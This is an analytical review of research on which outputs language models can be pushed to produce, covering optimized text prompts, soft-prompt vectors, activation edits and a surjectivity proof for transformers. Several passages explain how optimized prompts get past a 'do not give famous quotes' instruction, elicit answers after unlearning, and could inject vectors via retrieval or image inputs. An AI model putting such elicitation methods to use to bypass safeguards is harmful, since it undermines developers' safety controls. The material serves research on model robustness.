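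Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that they never observe compression of text outside the training data, but their results for paraphrased quotes complicate this. If ChatGPT's rewordings were new, then 11% of these new sentences had prompts shorter than themselves. Some rewordings may have been close to versions that circulate online, or so close to the original that a model that had memorized the quote needed little extra prompting. In either case, a ratio above one does not prove that a model saw that exact string. *Evaluating LLM Memorization Using Soft Token Sparsity* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, replaces the text prompt with soft tokens and reports that its measure also captures memorized knowledge beyond exact wording.

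Short prompts can also produce long strings that the model has never stored but can compute from a rule. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of "count from 1 to 1000", which makes a chat model write out a very long list. They set such cases aside because they are interested in creative works, but these cases matter as much as memorized ones for the reachable set.

The cutoff of one is also a choice. Ordinary compression software can shorten English text too, so the researchers considered counting a string as memorized only if the model compressed it more than SMAZ, a program designed for short strings. Far fewer strings met that standard. The share of quotes with a ratio above one grew with model size across four Pythia models, which ranged from 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

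Although the short prompts were rare, Schwarzschild and colleagues report that GCG can elicit any output, including the random strings, if the prompt is long enough. They give no success rate for this, and prompts longer than their targets add little to what a model could already output by copying the target from its prompt.

### Outputs that training tried to remove

The same method can show whether training has made a string unreachable or only harder to elicit. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They then tried to make it forget 5% of the data by training it to give those answers lower probability. After 16 steps, the model no longer completed any of the forgotten answers exactly when given the question. But for a considerable share of them, the search still found a prompt that was shorter than the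 answer and elicited it.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a version of Llama-2-chat that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They could elicit 57% of a set of Harry Potter answers from the original model and 50% from the modified one. The modified model usually avoided these answers when asked ordinary questions, so testing it only with such questions would have made the training look much more effective than it was.

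Imposed text also had a limited effect. In one test, the imposed text asked Llama-2-7B-chat for a famous quote, and the optimizer could add tokens after it. Two added tokens were enough to produce one particular quote. When the imposed text also told the model not to give famous quotes, the model refused the request if nothing was added, but the search found other short additions that produced the same quote. The paper reports an average compression ratio across five quotes of 6.54 with the prohibition and 4.74 without it. It also concludes that the prohibition made compression slightly harder, so the two figures are probably swapped.

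These ratios are higher than Pythia's partly because they count only the added tokens. The input also includes the request for a famous quote, which narrows the output to a small set of well-known sentences. The added tokens only need to determine which of those sentences the model produces.

### What ordinary requests reach

Optimized prompts show what someone can reach with hundreds of thousands of trials. Most people ask for what they want and may follow up with a correction if they don't get it. GenCtrl, a toolkit from Cheng and colleagues, estimates what this kind of prompting can reach. The target is a value of some attribute of the reply, such as a formality of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a reply within a set tolerance counts as reaching it.

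The procedure starts by dividing the range of the attribute into N bins. With a tolerance of 0.1 on the formality scale, there are 10. Next it draws requests at random from a fixed distribution, runs the dialogue for each, and records which bins the replies land in. Cheng and colleagues derive how many dialogues this takes:

1. Ignore any bin that a random dialogue hits with probability below p. These are too rare to count as reachable.
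2. A single dialogue misses a given remaining bin with probability at most 1 − p, so m independent dialogues all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m.
3. There are at most N such bins, so the probability of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m.
4. Require this to be at most δ, the accepted risk of error, and solve for m:

m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

The number of dialogues must also be at least N. With N = 10 and δ = p = 0.05, the formula gives ln(0.005)/ln(0.95) ≈ 103.3, so 104 dialogues are enough. The result requires no assumptions about the model.

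The researchers checked this figure with Gemma3-4B, an open model from Google. They used 10,000 replies as a stand-in for the model's true distribution and ran the estimate 200 times at different sample sizes. With 104 dialogues, the estimate contained every bin above the threshold in more than 95% of runs, consistent with the theorem. About 40 dialogues would have been enough in this case, so the bound was roughly 2.5 times the number needed.

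Cheng and colleagues repeated the procedure for 61 openings to find which values a user could reach regardless of how the conversation began. They call the values that appeared for all 61 openings the controllable set. For the confidence level to hold for all 61 estimates at once, each estimate can have only about a 0.03% risk of error. This raises the number of dialogues per opening from 104 to 204, or 12,444 in total for the formality task.

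The experiments used three small instruction-following models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Each dialogue opened with an unrelated conversation starter, followed by the request, either alone or with five worked examples. If the reply missed the target, the model received a fixed-template message giving the value it had produced and the target value, for up to five turns. The table gives the share of the target range in the controllable set after five turns, with the worked examples and greedy decoding.

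| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a given formality | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Sentence with a given average word length (2 to 10 letters) | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Even or odd integer | 0% | 100% | 50% |

No model did well on every task, and success on one task did not predict success on another. Gemma3-4B covered the whole formality range but only half of the even-or-odd task. Qwen3-4B succeeded on both but covered only 7% of the word-length range, often producing stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". Without the worked examples, none of the models covered the full formality range within five turns.

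Feedback helped less than one might expect. In one dialogue, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for a text that was 96.31% formal. Its first attempt scored 99.72%. It then wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64%. When told that this was too formal, it changed "at once" to "immediately", then to "without delay", then back to "at once", with little change in the scores.

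Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage of the formality range increased with size. But without examples, even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for picking levels at random.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and depends heavily on the model and the task. Their coverage figures exaggerate the fragility somewhat, because their definition counts a value as controllable if it can be reached from at least 90% of openings, while their estimate keeps only values that turned up for all 61. A value that can be reached from 95% of openings meets the definition but has only about a 4% chance (0.95^61) of turning up for all 61. The estimate is certain to include only values that every opening can reach, although they write that it cannot miss any controllable value. SmolLM3-3B's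 result on even and odd integers looks like an example of this problem. The model usually gave the right kind of number, but its coverage was zero because a few openings went wrong.

Coverage can also be misleadingly high, because it counts every value that turns up, whether or not the user asked for it. With sampling instead of greedy decoding, all three models reached 100% coverage on the even-or-odd task, although their answers matched the requests less well. A model that answered with random integers would probably score high too.

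Cheng and colleagues note that their theorem's guarantee applies only to the distribution of requests they chose, and that a different distribution needs a new estimate. A value missing from the estimated set may still be easy to reach with another prompt. If one request in a thousand produces some value, 104 random requests will miss it about 90% of the time. The researchers also checked by hand that some input does produce the requested formality levels, including the extremes near 0 and 1. SmolLM3-3B's 57% coverage therefore measures how well it responds to a certain way of asking, and the full set of formality levels that prompts can make it produce may be much larger.

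## How much text can one optimized vector call up?

Under greedy decoding, a prompt of one text token can select at most V different outputs, where V is the vocabulary size. A soft prompt of one vector replaces that token with thousands of numbers that an optimizer can set freely, so it can select far more. One vector is too short to spell out a long target for the model to copy, so if it makes a frozen model write a long passage, the information about that passage must come from the vector's numbers and from what the model already predicts about text.

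### Training a vector on one text

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained a separate vector for each text. For a passage of N tokens, t₁ to t_N, the procedure is:

1. Fill a vector m with random numbers and place it in front of the passage.
2. Run the frozen model once on the whole input. At each position the model computes probabilities for the next token, given m and the passage so far.
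3. Compute the loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens:

L = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | m, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

4. Compute how L would change with each entry of m, and move the entries a little in the direction that lowers it. The model's parameters stay fixed.
5. Repeat until the correct token is the most probable one at every position, or until 5,000 steps have passed.

A run of 5,000 steps took between a dozen seconds and 20 minutes on one data-center GPU, depending on the model and the length of the passage.

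In training, the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, a setup known as teacher forcing. In use, it receives only m and its own output. The two give the same result if every prediction is correct, because the model then generates t₁ from m, its input for the second token is the same as in training, and so on to the end. After a single wrong token, greedy decoding continues from a different text and may never return to the target.

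Kuratov and colleagues count a length as reached if more than 99% of tokens are correct under teacher forcing, which allows up to 15 errors in a passage of 1,568 tokens. They call the reconstruction lossless, but their threshold is slightly weaker than the greedy definition of reaching an output.

### The longest texts

The researchers used three kinds of text: passages from old books, fan fiction published after October 2024 (too recent for the models to have trained on), and random words from a list of 100,000 common ones. They tested 50 book passages at each of 16 lengths. The table gives the longest length that met the 99% standard with one vector, and how much information the vector supplied.

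| Model | Book passages (tokens) | Random words (tokens) | Bits supplied, books | Bits supplied, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Mamba 1.4B | 512 | 288 | 1,600 | 2,062 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

The limit for Llama-3.1 8B lies somewhere between 1,568 tokens and 2,048, the next length tested. The effect also occurs in Mamba, which has no self-attention, so it isn't specific to transformers.

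Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, independently ran a stricter test. They trained one vector per text in the same way, but counted a text only if the model reproduced it perfectly and ended it at the right place. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on all 60 texts, which came from a recent English blog post and the Spanish-language website of a Uruguayan university. The longest set of texts averaged 237 tokens. Finding a vector for a 1,000-character passage took about 700 steps, or two minutes.

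Sastre and Rosá's smaller models did much worse. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced only one of 20 blog passages of about 213 tokens, and it failed on five of 20 passages of about 23 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues report 512 tokens for a model of the same name and size. The difference probably comes mostly from the optimizer. For the small models, Sastre and Rosá used a learning rate 20 to 100 times higher than Kuratov and colleagues did, and they stopped after 3,000 steps.

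### Familiar and unfamiliar text

The old books are part of the Pile, so the Pythia models had probably trained on them, but this gave no visible advantage. With one optimized vector, Pythia 160M reproduced 80 tokens of either the books or the new fan fiction, and Llama-3.1 8B reproduced 1,568 tokens of either. Kuratov and colleagues conclude that capacity doesn't depend on familiarity with a text or on knowledge of natural language.

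The second half of this conclusion holds only if we measure capacity in bits. The number of bits in a passage, for a given model, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Kuratov and colleagues computed this number with and without the vector. The difference, shown in the last two columns of the table, was nearly constant for each model, whatever the passage's length. If a passage had fewer bits than this constant, the model reproduced it perfectly from the vector. If it had more, the vector removed about the same number of bits and the rest remained as errors.

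For Llama-3.1 8B, the constant is about 4,900 bits on book passages, or 3.1 bits per token over 1,568 tokens. Random words are harder to predict and carry about 5.7 bits per token, so a similar number of bits covers only about half as many tokens. The model's knowledge of language therefore roughly doubles the length of text that the vector can call up. The constant is only approximate, since for the Pythia and Mamba models in the table, the vectors supplied 26% to 40% more bits on random words than on books.

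The same rule explains why training on the books didn't help. A model that has trained on a book once or twice usually can't recite it, so an average passage is still about as surprising to the model as a new one. If the model had memorized a passage, the passage would contain very few bits of information for the model, and a vector could call up a much longer stretch. This fits Schwarzschild and colleagues' finding that a few text tokens can elicit a famous quote.

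### What the random words show

Random words have no grammar or topic to help the model predict the next word, so the vector has to supply nearly all of that information. A vector can do this for hundreds of tokens, which is strong evidence that soft prompts can reach text far outside what people write. Without the vector, the model gives such a passage a very low probability.

The 792-token length overstates how much arbitrary text one vector can call up. Many of the words consist of several tokens, and the first token of a word makes the rest easier to guess. Tokens drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary carry at least 17 bits each on average. If the constant also holds for them, 4,541 bits cover only about 270 such tokens. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that drawing words from a dictionary may slightly overestimate capacity, but by this arithmetic the overestimate is about threefold.

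The results also cover only sampled texts. A success rate of 60 out of 60, as in Sastre and Rosá's tests, is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%. Even if every sampled text succeeds, some strings of the same length might have no vector that produces them.

### Bits in the vector and bits in the text

The vector for Llama-3.1 8B has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Specifying one arbitrary token from the model's vocabulary of 128,256 takes log₂(128,256) ≈ 16.97 bits, so one vector can encode at most about 3,860 arbitrary tokens.

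At about 17 bits per token, a passage of 1,568 tokens takes about 26,600 bits, or 41% of the vector's capacity. But this rate treats every token as equally likely, and most of a book passage is predictable. Measured by the model's own probabilities, the vector supplied about 4,900 bits, or 7% of its capacity.

The headline compression ratio of 1,568 to one compares the number of tokens with the number of vectors, not their sizes in bits. Kuratov and colleagues calculate that the vector takes up about 1.25 times as much disk space as the plain text. Standard compression programs shrank the same books to less than half their size.

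One reason for the unused capacity is that many different vectors produce the same text, so some of the storage only distinguishes between vectors with the same output. Kuratov and colleagues trained vectors for the same 64-token passages from different random starting points. Vectors for the same passage pointed in quite different directions, and were often no more alike than vectors for different passages.

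The researchers also report that the 8B Llama model uses its vector much more fully than the 3B model, and suggest that the number of parameters matters apart from the width of the vector. This comparison depends on a doubtful width for the 3B model's vector. They list 4,096 entries for both models, while Sastre and Rosá list 3,072 for the 3B model. With 3,072, the additional tokens that the vector lets each model predict correctly on random words come to about 16% of the theoretical limit for both models. With 4,096, the figure for the 3B model would be 12%. On book passages, a small gap remains even with 3,072 (25% for the 3B model and 28% for the 8B model).

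### How capacity grows with more and wider vectors

The idea of measuring this kind of control is older than these experiments. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, added an optimized perturbation to the activations just after the embedding layer, at the first *a* positions of the input. Because Fort put no limit on the size of the perturbation, this is equivalent to replacing those embeddings with a soft prompt. The targets were tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. The longest target that the perturbation could fix followed a simple law:

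t_max = κ · f · a / n

Here f is the fraction of entries that the optimizer may change, and n is the number of inputs, each with its own target, that one perturbation has to work for. The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one vector controls. Among the Pythia models, κ was about 24 for the 70M-parameter model, 36 for 160M, 70 for 410M, 128 for 1.4B and 105 for 2.8B.

Fort also predicted that κ should be proportional to the width of the vector, d. The argument is that each output bit costs a fixed number χ of input bits. One vector holds 16·d bits and each output token requires log₂ V, so

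κ = 16·d / (χ · log₂ V)

χ was between 15 and 25 for the Pythia models, 29 for a model trained on children's stories, and 49 for Phi-1, a small Microsoft model, though Fort calls χ remarkably constant.

Later experiments by Kuratov and colleagues provide a test of both predictions. Capacity did grow almost linearly with the number of vectors. Pythia 160M reproduced 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors, which nearly filled its context window, and Llama-3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16. That is 63 and 448 tokens per vector, somewhat fewer than the 80 and 512 they reproduced from a single vector. Kuratov and colleagues extrapolate that 128 vectors could make Llama-3.1 8B write out all of *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens, but this is far beyond any length they tested. Meyer and colleagues also found nearly linear growth with one to five vectors.

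The prediction about width was less accurate. Five models with 1 to 1.4 billion parameters all have vectors of 2,048 entries, but the number of tokens one vector could call up ranged from 128 (OPT 1.3B) to 512 (Llama-3.2 1B and Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B). Both studies also found that Pythia 2.8B controls fewer tokens per vector than Pythia 1.4B, although its vectors are wider. Width limits how many tokens a vector can control, but how close a model comes to that limit seems to depend on how it was trained.

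The two studies can also be compared on random text. Kuratov and colleagues measured bits on random words, which at 15.6 bits per free token for Pythia convert to 32, 40 and 71 tokens for the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models. Fort's figures are 36, 70 and 128, and may be higher because of a looser criterion. Fort's plot captions describe the success rate as the fraction of target tokens predicted correctly, and t_max is the length at which that rate falls to 50%. If the captions are right, half of the tokens at that length are wrong.

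A perturbed vector's control over the output weakens only slowly as more text separates it from the target. In Pythia 70M, Fort placed random tokens between the two. Up to about 100 tokens made no visible difference, and with about 2,000, one vector still controlled around eight output tokens, down from 24.

Text prompts were far weaker on the same model. With a greedy search over one token position at a time, Fort needed about eight prompt tokens for each random target token. For a single target token, the search needed about 12 prompt tokens to succeed half the time. Bhargava and colleagues found a similar rate on a much larger model, where prompts of up to ten tokens reached 46% of targets drawn uniformly at random. Per bit of input, however, text was more efficient, taking about 8 bits of prompt to control one bit of output, compared with about 22 for vectors. Fort's explanation is that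 models train on tokens and never encounter arbitrary vectors.

### Writing hundreds of tokens in one pass

Ordinary decoding feeds each generated token back into the model, so the vector only has to supply what the text so far doesn't already predict. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) removed this feedback in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*. They trained two vectors, e and m, and gave the frozen model the input e, m, m, …, m, with as many positions as the target has tokens. They ran the model once and took the most probable token at every position, so no position received a token of the text. The positions differed only in how many copies of m came before them.

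Llama-3.1 8B produced up to 724 tokens of natural text this way and up to 512 tokens of random words, again with at least 99% of them correct. For natural text, this is roughly half the length that ordinary decoding allows. Text that the model itself had generated was no easier to produce than books or fan fiction, plausibly because the model's skill at predicting a word from the preceding words helps much less when it isn't given those words.

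Two separate vectors were necessary. Repeating a single vector at all positions gave 45% accuracy for texts of two tokens and 1% for texts of 256. But the two vectors don't both have to be specific to the text. Llama-3.2 1B could use one m for 256 different passages of 256 tokens each, with a separate e for each passage. Using the best of ten random starts, it reproduced nearly all of them perfectly. Its accuracy over all starts averaged 83%.

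These outputs aren't in the reachable set under greedy decoding, because the program reads them off differently. Given the same vectors, a standard decoder would generate one token after the last m and continue from there.

Mezentsev and Oseledets also found that vectors for the same text were almost always closer together than vectors for different texts. Moving in a straight line between two vectors for the same text broke the reconstruction, as Kuratov and colleagues had found with ordinary decoding. But they could train a gently curved path between the two vectors along which the reconstruction kept working. The longest such path was only 1.2 times the length of the straight line. In this setting, the vectors for a text seem to form one curved, connected region rather than isolated points. Nobody has reported the same test for ordinary decoding, so the scattered solutions that Kuratov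 and colleagues found might also be connected.

The vectors contain information beyond the target's tokens. Mezentsev and Oseledets had each model write several continuations of the same opening passage and trained vectors for each continuation. Vectors for continuations of the same opening were more similar than vectors for equally similar texts with different openings. The vector seems to encode something about a context in which the text would be a natural continuation.

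Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, investigated what each of the two vectors encodes. They made typo-ridden and paraphrased versions of the same texts and trained vectors for each version with Llama-3.2 1B. In two-dimensional plots, the m vectors of versions with the same meaning clustered together more clearly than the e vectors did. This evidence is visual, and such plots can distort distances. They then trained e to resemble a standard numerical summary of the text's meaning. When they weighted this goal lightly, e remained unrelated to the summary, and when they weighted it heavily, the text was reconstructed less accurately. When they required only that texts with similar meanings have similar e vectors, the reconstruction remained accurate. Many different vectors work for each text, so the optimizer can satisfy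 an additional requirement if that requirement is loose enough.

### Searching a small space of interventions

All these experiments started from a known text and fitted a vector to it. Agarwal, Angell and colleagues (2026), in *BOReFT*, asked what else lies in the space between such solutions. They changed one activation inside a frozen model, after the first layer and at one token position, using a form of edit from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*:

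h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here h is the original activation, with 2,048 entries in the Llama-3.2 1B model they used. The edit changes h only along the 64 directions that the matrix R picks out. The matrices R and W are the same for all targets, so once they are trained, only the 64 numbers in b vary. Each b is a code that makes the model produce a certain distribution of outputs.

For a word-guessing task, they trained the matrices on 3,072 words with definitions. The training made each word likely under its own code, kept the codes near each other, and encouraged each code to produce related words too. They then defined a search region B, a box that covers the range of the training codes in each of the 64 dimensions. The reachable set at temperature τ and threshold θ is

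R_τ(θ) = { s : sup over b in B of P_b(s) ≥ θ }

In words, it contains every string s that has probability at least θ under some code in the box. This applies the threshold sense of reaching an output to activations instead of prompts.

Their main theoretical result concerns strings outside the training set. Suppose that every training target has a code that produces it with probability at least θ, where θ is above one half. Then no other string is guaranteed to be reachable, however many training targets or dimensions there are. To prove this, they construct a decoder that favors the training strings near their codes. At the first token where another string departs from all the training strings, the decoder gives that token a probability below one half for every code. A string's probability can't exceed that of any of its tokens, so no code reaches the other string. The construction allows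 any smooth function from codes to token scores, which is a much broader class than transformers with this kind of edit. The theorem shows that reproducing the training targets isn't enough to prove wider coverage, but it doesn't show whether a real language model would have it.

In practice, the box did contain new outputs. In the word game, the program guesses a hidden word, and its only feedback is how similar the guess is in meaning. With 500 guesses per run, the search found the hidden word in 8 of 15 runs on words outside the training set, while the best competing method found it in 3. Those 15 runs covered only five different words. On training words, the search succeeded in only 6 of 15 runs. Those words should be reachable, since the training fitted a code to each of them, so most of these failures probably come from the search and not from gaps in the reachable set.

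The words averaged only two tokens, so these results provide little evidence about length. A code of 64 numbers at 16 bits each holds 1,024 bits, enough in principle to specify about 60 arbitrary tokens. In a second experiment, the outputs were molecules written as strings of about 31 tokens. The training molecules had predicted activities of at most 0.04 against the protein JNK3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best molecule found by the search scored 0.94, but the best score in each of five runs averaged 0.37.

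### What access the optimizer needs

Finding these vectors by gradient descent requires the model's parameters, so in practice only the developer can do it unless the model is open. Chatbot users can't use the vectors either, because they can only enter text. A vector trained for one model has no defined meaning in another, which may not use vectors of the same width.

Fort points out two kinds of system in which outsiders might bypass the text interface. Some retrieval systems encode documents as vectors and insert them directly into the model, so whoever controls the retrieval pipeline controls those vectors. Many models that accept images also insert the encoded image between the text embeddings. An attacker who controls only the image would have to find pixels that the encoder turns into suitable vectors, which is harder than the problem Fort tested.

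## Does the transformer architecture allow every output?

Experiments with optimized vectors test only samples of targets, but a proof about the architecture could cover all outputs. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025, revised 2026) proves that a stack of transformer layers can output any sequence of vectors. This does not by itself show that a model can write any text, because it turns each output vector into a token and reads that token back in as it writes.

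### What "almost always surjective" means

A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. For example, x³ is surjective on the real numbers, but x² is not, because it is never negative. Jiang and Haghtalab treat the layers of a network with frozen parameters as a function from n input vectors to n output vectors, each with d entries.

Whether this function is surjective can depend on the parameters. For example, many networks output the same thing for every input if all their parameters are zero. An architecture is *almost always surjective* if the parameter settings for which the function isn't surjective have zero volume in the space of all settings, as a line has zero area in a plane. Under this definition, a network still counts as surjective if the outputs it can't produce have zero volume.

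If a layer multiplies its input by a d × d matrix that maps one or more directions to zero, its outputs fill only a lower-dimensional subspace. But drawing the entries at random from a continuous distribution produces such a matrix with probability zero.

Applying this to trained models requires assuming that training doesn't lead to the exceptional settings. Some evidence suggests that gradient descent favors matrices that nearly flatten many directions. Jiang and Haghtalab reply that these matrices are still surjective because they only shrink those directions, although some outputs may then require very large or unusual inputs. The standard transformer doesn't require this assumption, because the proof below works for every parameter setting.

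Surjectivity is easy to confuse with injectivity, which means that no two inputs give the same output. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that transformers map different text prompts to different internal vectors, and billions of tests on six models found no two prompts that shared a vector. The counting argument of Mishra and colleagues shows that this function from text to vectors can't also be surjective.

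### The proof for one layer

Each transformer layer has two parts, self-attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. In most current models, both parts have the same form:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

Here x is the incoming vector and f is the attention or the MLP. LN is layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a roughly fixed size. The x in front is the residual connection, which carries the input past f unchanged. Jiang and Haghtalab show that g can output any vector y:

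1. However large x is, LN(x) stays within a bounded region. Since f is continuous, its outputs on that region are also bounded. Call the bound on their length M.
2. The input we want satisfies x + f(LN(x)) = y, which we can rearrange to x = y − f(LN(x)). If we define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)), the wanted input is a fixed point of F, a vector that F leaves unchanged.
3. F(x) is never longer than ‖y‖ + M. So F sends the ball of all vectors of length at most R = ‖y‖ + M + 1 into itself.
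4. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, every continuous function from a ball into itself has a fixed point. This is an input that produces y.

We can check the argument with single numbers. Let the normalization be N(x) = x/√(x² + 1), which always lies between −1 and 1, and let f(z) = −3z, so M = 3. To get the output y = 2, we need a fixed point of F(x) = 2 + 3N(x), whose values lie between −1 and 5. F(x) is greater than x at x = −6 and smaller at x = 6, so the two must be equal somewhere in between. This happens at x ≈ 4.94, where x − 3N(x) ≈ 4.94 − 3 × 0.98 ≈ 2. The output 0 has three inputs (0 and about ±2.83), so this function, though surjective, is not injective.

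The proof needs only a continuous and bounded normalization, so it also covers common alternatives such as RMSNorm. However, the paper's formula for LN is not continuous everywhere, because it divides by the length of the vector after subtracting the mean, which is zero when all entries are equal. The result can fail when the normalization has a jump like this. For example, if N(x) were 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x, and f(z) = 3z, then g would never output a number strictly between −3 and 3. Software implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which removes the jump and makes the proof valid.

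To extend the proof to sequences, Jiang and Haghtalab treat the n vectors as one long vector of n·d numbers. The normalized sequence is still bounded, so the same steps apply even though attention mixes the positions. For stacked layers, we find an input to the last layer that produces the desired output, make that input the target for the layer below, and continue down to the first layer.

Because x = y − f(LN(x)), the input always lies within distance M of the output. In the example with single numbers, an output of 1,000 requires an input of about 1,003. The residual connection therefore makes the layer surjective, while f, which contains nearly everything the model has learned, adds only a bounded correction. The proof also works for an untrained network with random parameters. Jiang and Haghtalab note that even the identity function, which returns its input, is surjective, and that they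 deliberately treat whether someone can elicit an output as a separate question from how capable the model is.

### Components that fail on their own

Without the residual connection and normalization around them, some components are not almost always surjective, meaning that the parameter settings where they are not surjective have positive volume. They may still be surjective at other settings.

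For some parameter settings, attention can't produce every output. In a sequence of two vectors, the second output is a weighted average of two terms, one computed from each input. With these settings, the weight on the second term falls so quickly as the second input grows that the weighted term shrinks toward zero. Once the first output is fixed, the second therefore can't exceed a certain length.

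An MLP can't produce every output if its activation function, the nonlinear step applied to each entry, has a lower limit. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so an output entry that sums ReLU values with positive weights can't fall below a fixed number. The same argument applies to GeLU, the activation function in GPT-2.

Jiang and Haghtalab also list a two-layer MLP with LeakyReLU as almost always surjective if its hidden layer is at least as wide as its input. LeakyReLU keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a small constant α. The claim fails when the hidden layer is wider than the input. With one input and two hidden units, LeakyReLU(x) + LeakyReLU(−x) equals (1 − α)|x|, which is never negative, and small changes to the parameters don't make the function surjective. In an appendix, they prove a version with a stricter condition and write that their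 method gives no clean result for general MLPs. The transformer proof doesn't depend on this claim.

Early transformers applied layer normalization after the residual addition, as LN(x + f(x)), which confines every output to a surface of fixed size. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that, with one kind of MLP, a single such layer almost always reaches the whole surface. Their proof doesn't extend to a stack of layers, because every input to the second layer lies on that surface, and they leave this case to future work.

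### Recovering inputs for GPT-2

To choose a token, a model scores each token i by the inner product b·hᵢ, where b is the last layer's vector and hᵢ is a stored vector for that token. If hᵢ has a larger inner product with itself than with any other token's vector, then b = λhᵢ gives token i the highest score, and its probability approaches one as λ grows. Since the layers can output any b, some input makes this token the greedy choice. GPT-2 normalizes b once more before computing the scores, which limits λ, so the probability may have a ceiling below one. Because the output layer computes all V token scores from only the d numbers in b, some tokens may not have the highest score for any b.

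Brouwer's theorem guarantees that an input exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Jiang and Haghtalab searched with gradient descent. In GPT-2, each position can use only itself and earlier positions, so they could solve for one input vector at a time:

1. Choose an output vector for every position so that together they decode to the target text.
2. Start the first input vector at zero and adjust it for 200 steps to reduce the squared distance between the model's first output and the first target vector.
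3. Freeze that input vector, do the same for the second position, and continue to the end.

They tried 20 sentences of 7 to 37 words from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, years after GPT-2's release, and 25 strings of random tokens, one for each even length from 2 to 50 tokens. The search succeeded for all 45. It took about 10 seconds per token on a data-center GPU, or roughly eight and a half minutes for the longest random string.

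The experiment goes beyond the theorem by showing that gradient descent easily finds these inputs in GPT-2. But it is weak evidence of how far a small input can steer a model, because the method uses one input vector for every output token. Even in the smallest GPT-2, each vector has 768 entries, the same as in Pythia 160M, and can hold as much information as nearly 800 tokens. The input can therefore hold far more information than the output.

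Like Mezentsev and Oseledets, Jiang and Haghtalab read all the tokens from one run of the model, one per position, without feeding any back in. The input vectors they found would therefore not make GPT-2 write the target sentence in ordinary generation.

### Feeding the output back in

Jiang and Haghtalab also prove a result in the opposite direction for a model that takes two steps. The model receives n input vectors and computes an output vector b₁ at the last position. It then appends b₁ to the input and computes b₂ at the new position. No transformer of the standard form can produce every pair (b₁, b₂):

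- In each layer, attention adds a weighted average of bounded vectors to the vector at a position, and the MLP adds another bounded vector. One layer can therefore move the vector at a position only a limited distance, whatever the rest of the sequence contains.
- Adding up these limits over all layers gives a constant C, which depends only on the parameters.
- The input at the new position is b₁, so ‖b₂ − b₁‖ ≤ C.

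For example, if b₁ is the zero vector, no prompt of any length can make the norm of b₂ exceed C, whatever the model's parameters. This is again because the residual connection keeps each position's output near its input, and the optimizer can no longer freely choose the input at the new position.

By contrast, Jiang and Haghtalab prove that for a robot controller that alternates between observations and actions, almost any sequence of actions has a sequence of observations that produces it. This is because a new observation, which an attacker may choose, comes right before each action. However, the theorem treats observations as arbitrary vectors, and real sensors can produce only some of them.

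The two-step theorem doesn't show that a language model is unable to write any particular text. A deployed model converts b₁ into a token and feeds in that token's embedding, e, instead of b₁ itself. The same reasoning then gives ‖b₂ − e‖ ≤ C. This bound makes a two-token string unreachable only if no vector within distance C of e decodes to the second token. In trained models, C is probably large compared with the distances that matter here. After the word "the", a model has to be able to predict thousands of different nouns, depending on the earlier text, so each of those nouns must be decodable from some vector within C of the embedding of "the".

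The surjectivity theorem guarantees just as little about generated text. With a soft prompt, it covers only the first generated token, and only if the optimizer controls the last input position. If other text follows the soft prompt, the last input is a token embedding that the optimizer can't change, and the output must stay within C of it. For longer outputs, the evidence that soft prompts can reach arbitrary text is still experimental.

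### Safety guarantees and evidence of copying

Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that, at least in theory, safety training can't prevent common architectures from producing harmful outputs, and that an attacker with enough information and computing power can elicit any behavior. Their proof supports this only for an attacker who sets every input vector and reads an output at every position, not for someone who types text into a chatbot and receives generated text. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest it may even be reassuring.

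They also point out that an input may exist but be hard to find. They think this difficulty offers little protection, because an attacker needs to succeed only sometimes and jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) are common. This is a fair argument against relying on difficulty. But most known jailbreaks are text prompts, which the theorem doesn't cover, so how common they are isn't evidence that surjectivity causes them.

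An attacker also has to know the output in advance. Jiang and Haghtalab compare the attack to asking a model to repeat a sentence, which can't reveal anything the attacker doesn't already know. They consider the risk moderate for language models and greater for robots, since an attacker may know exactly which path would make a drone hit a target.

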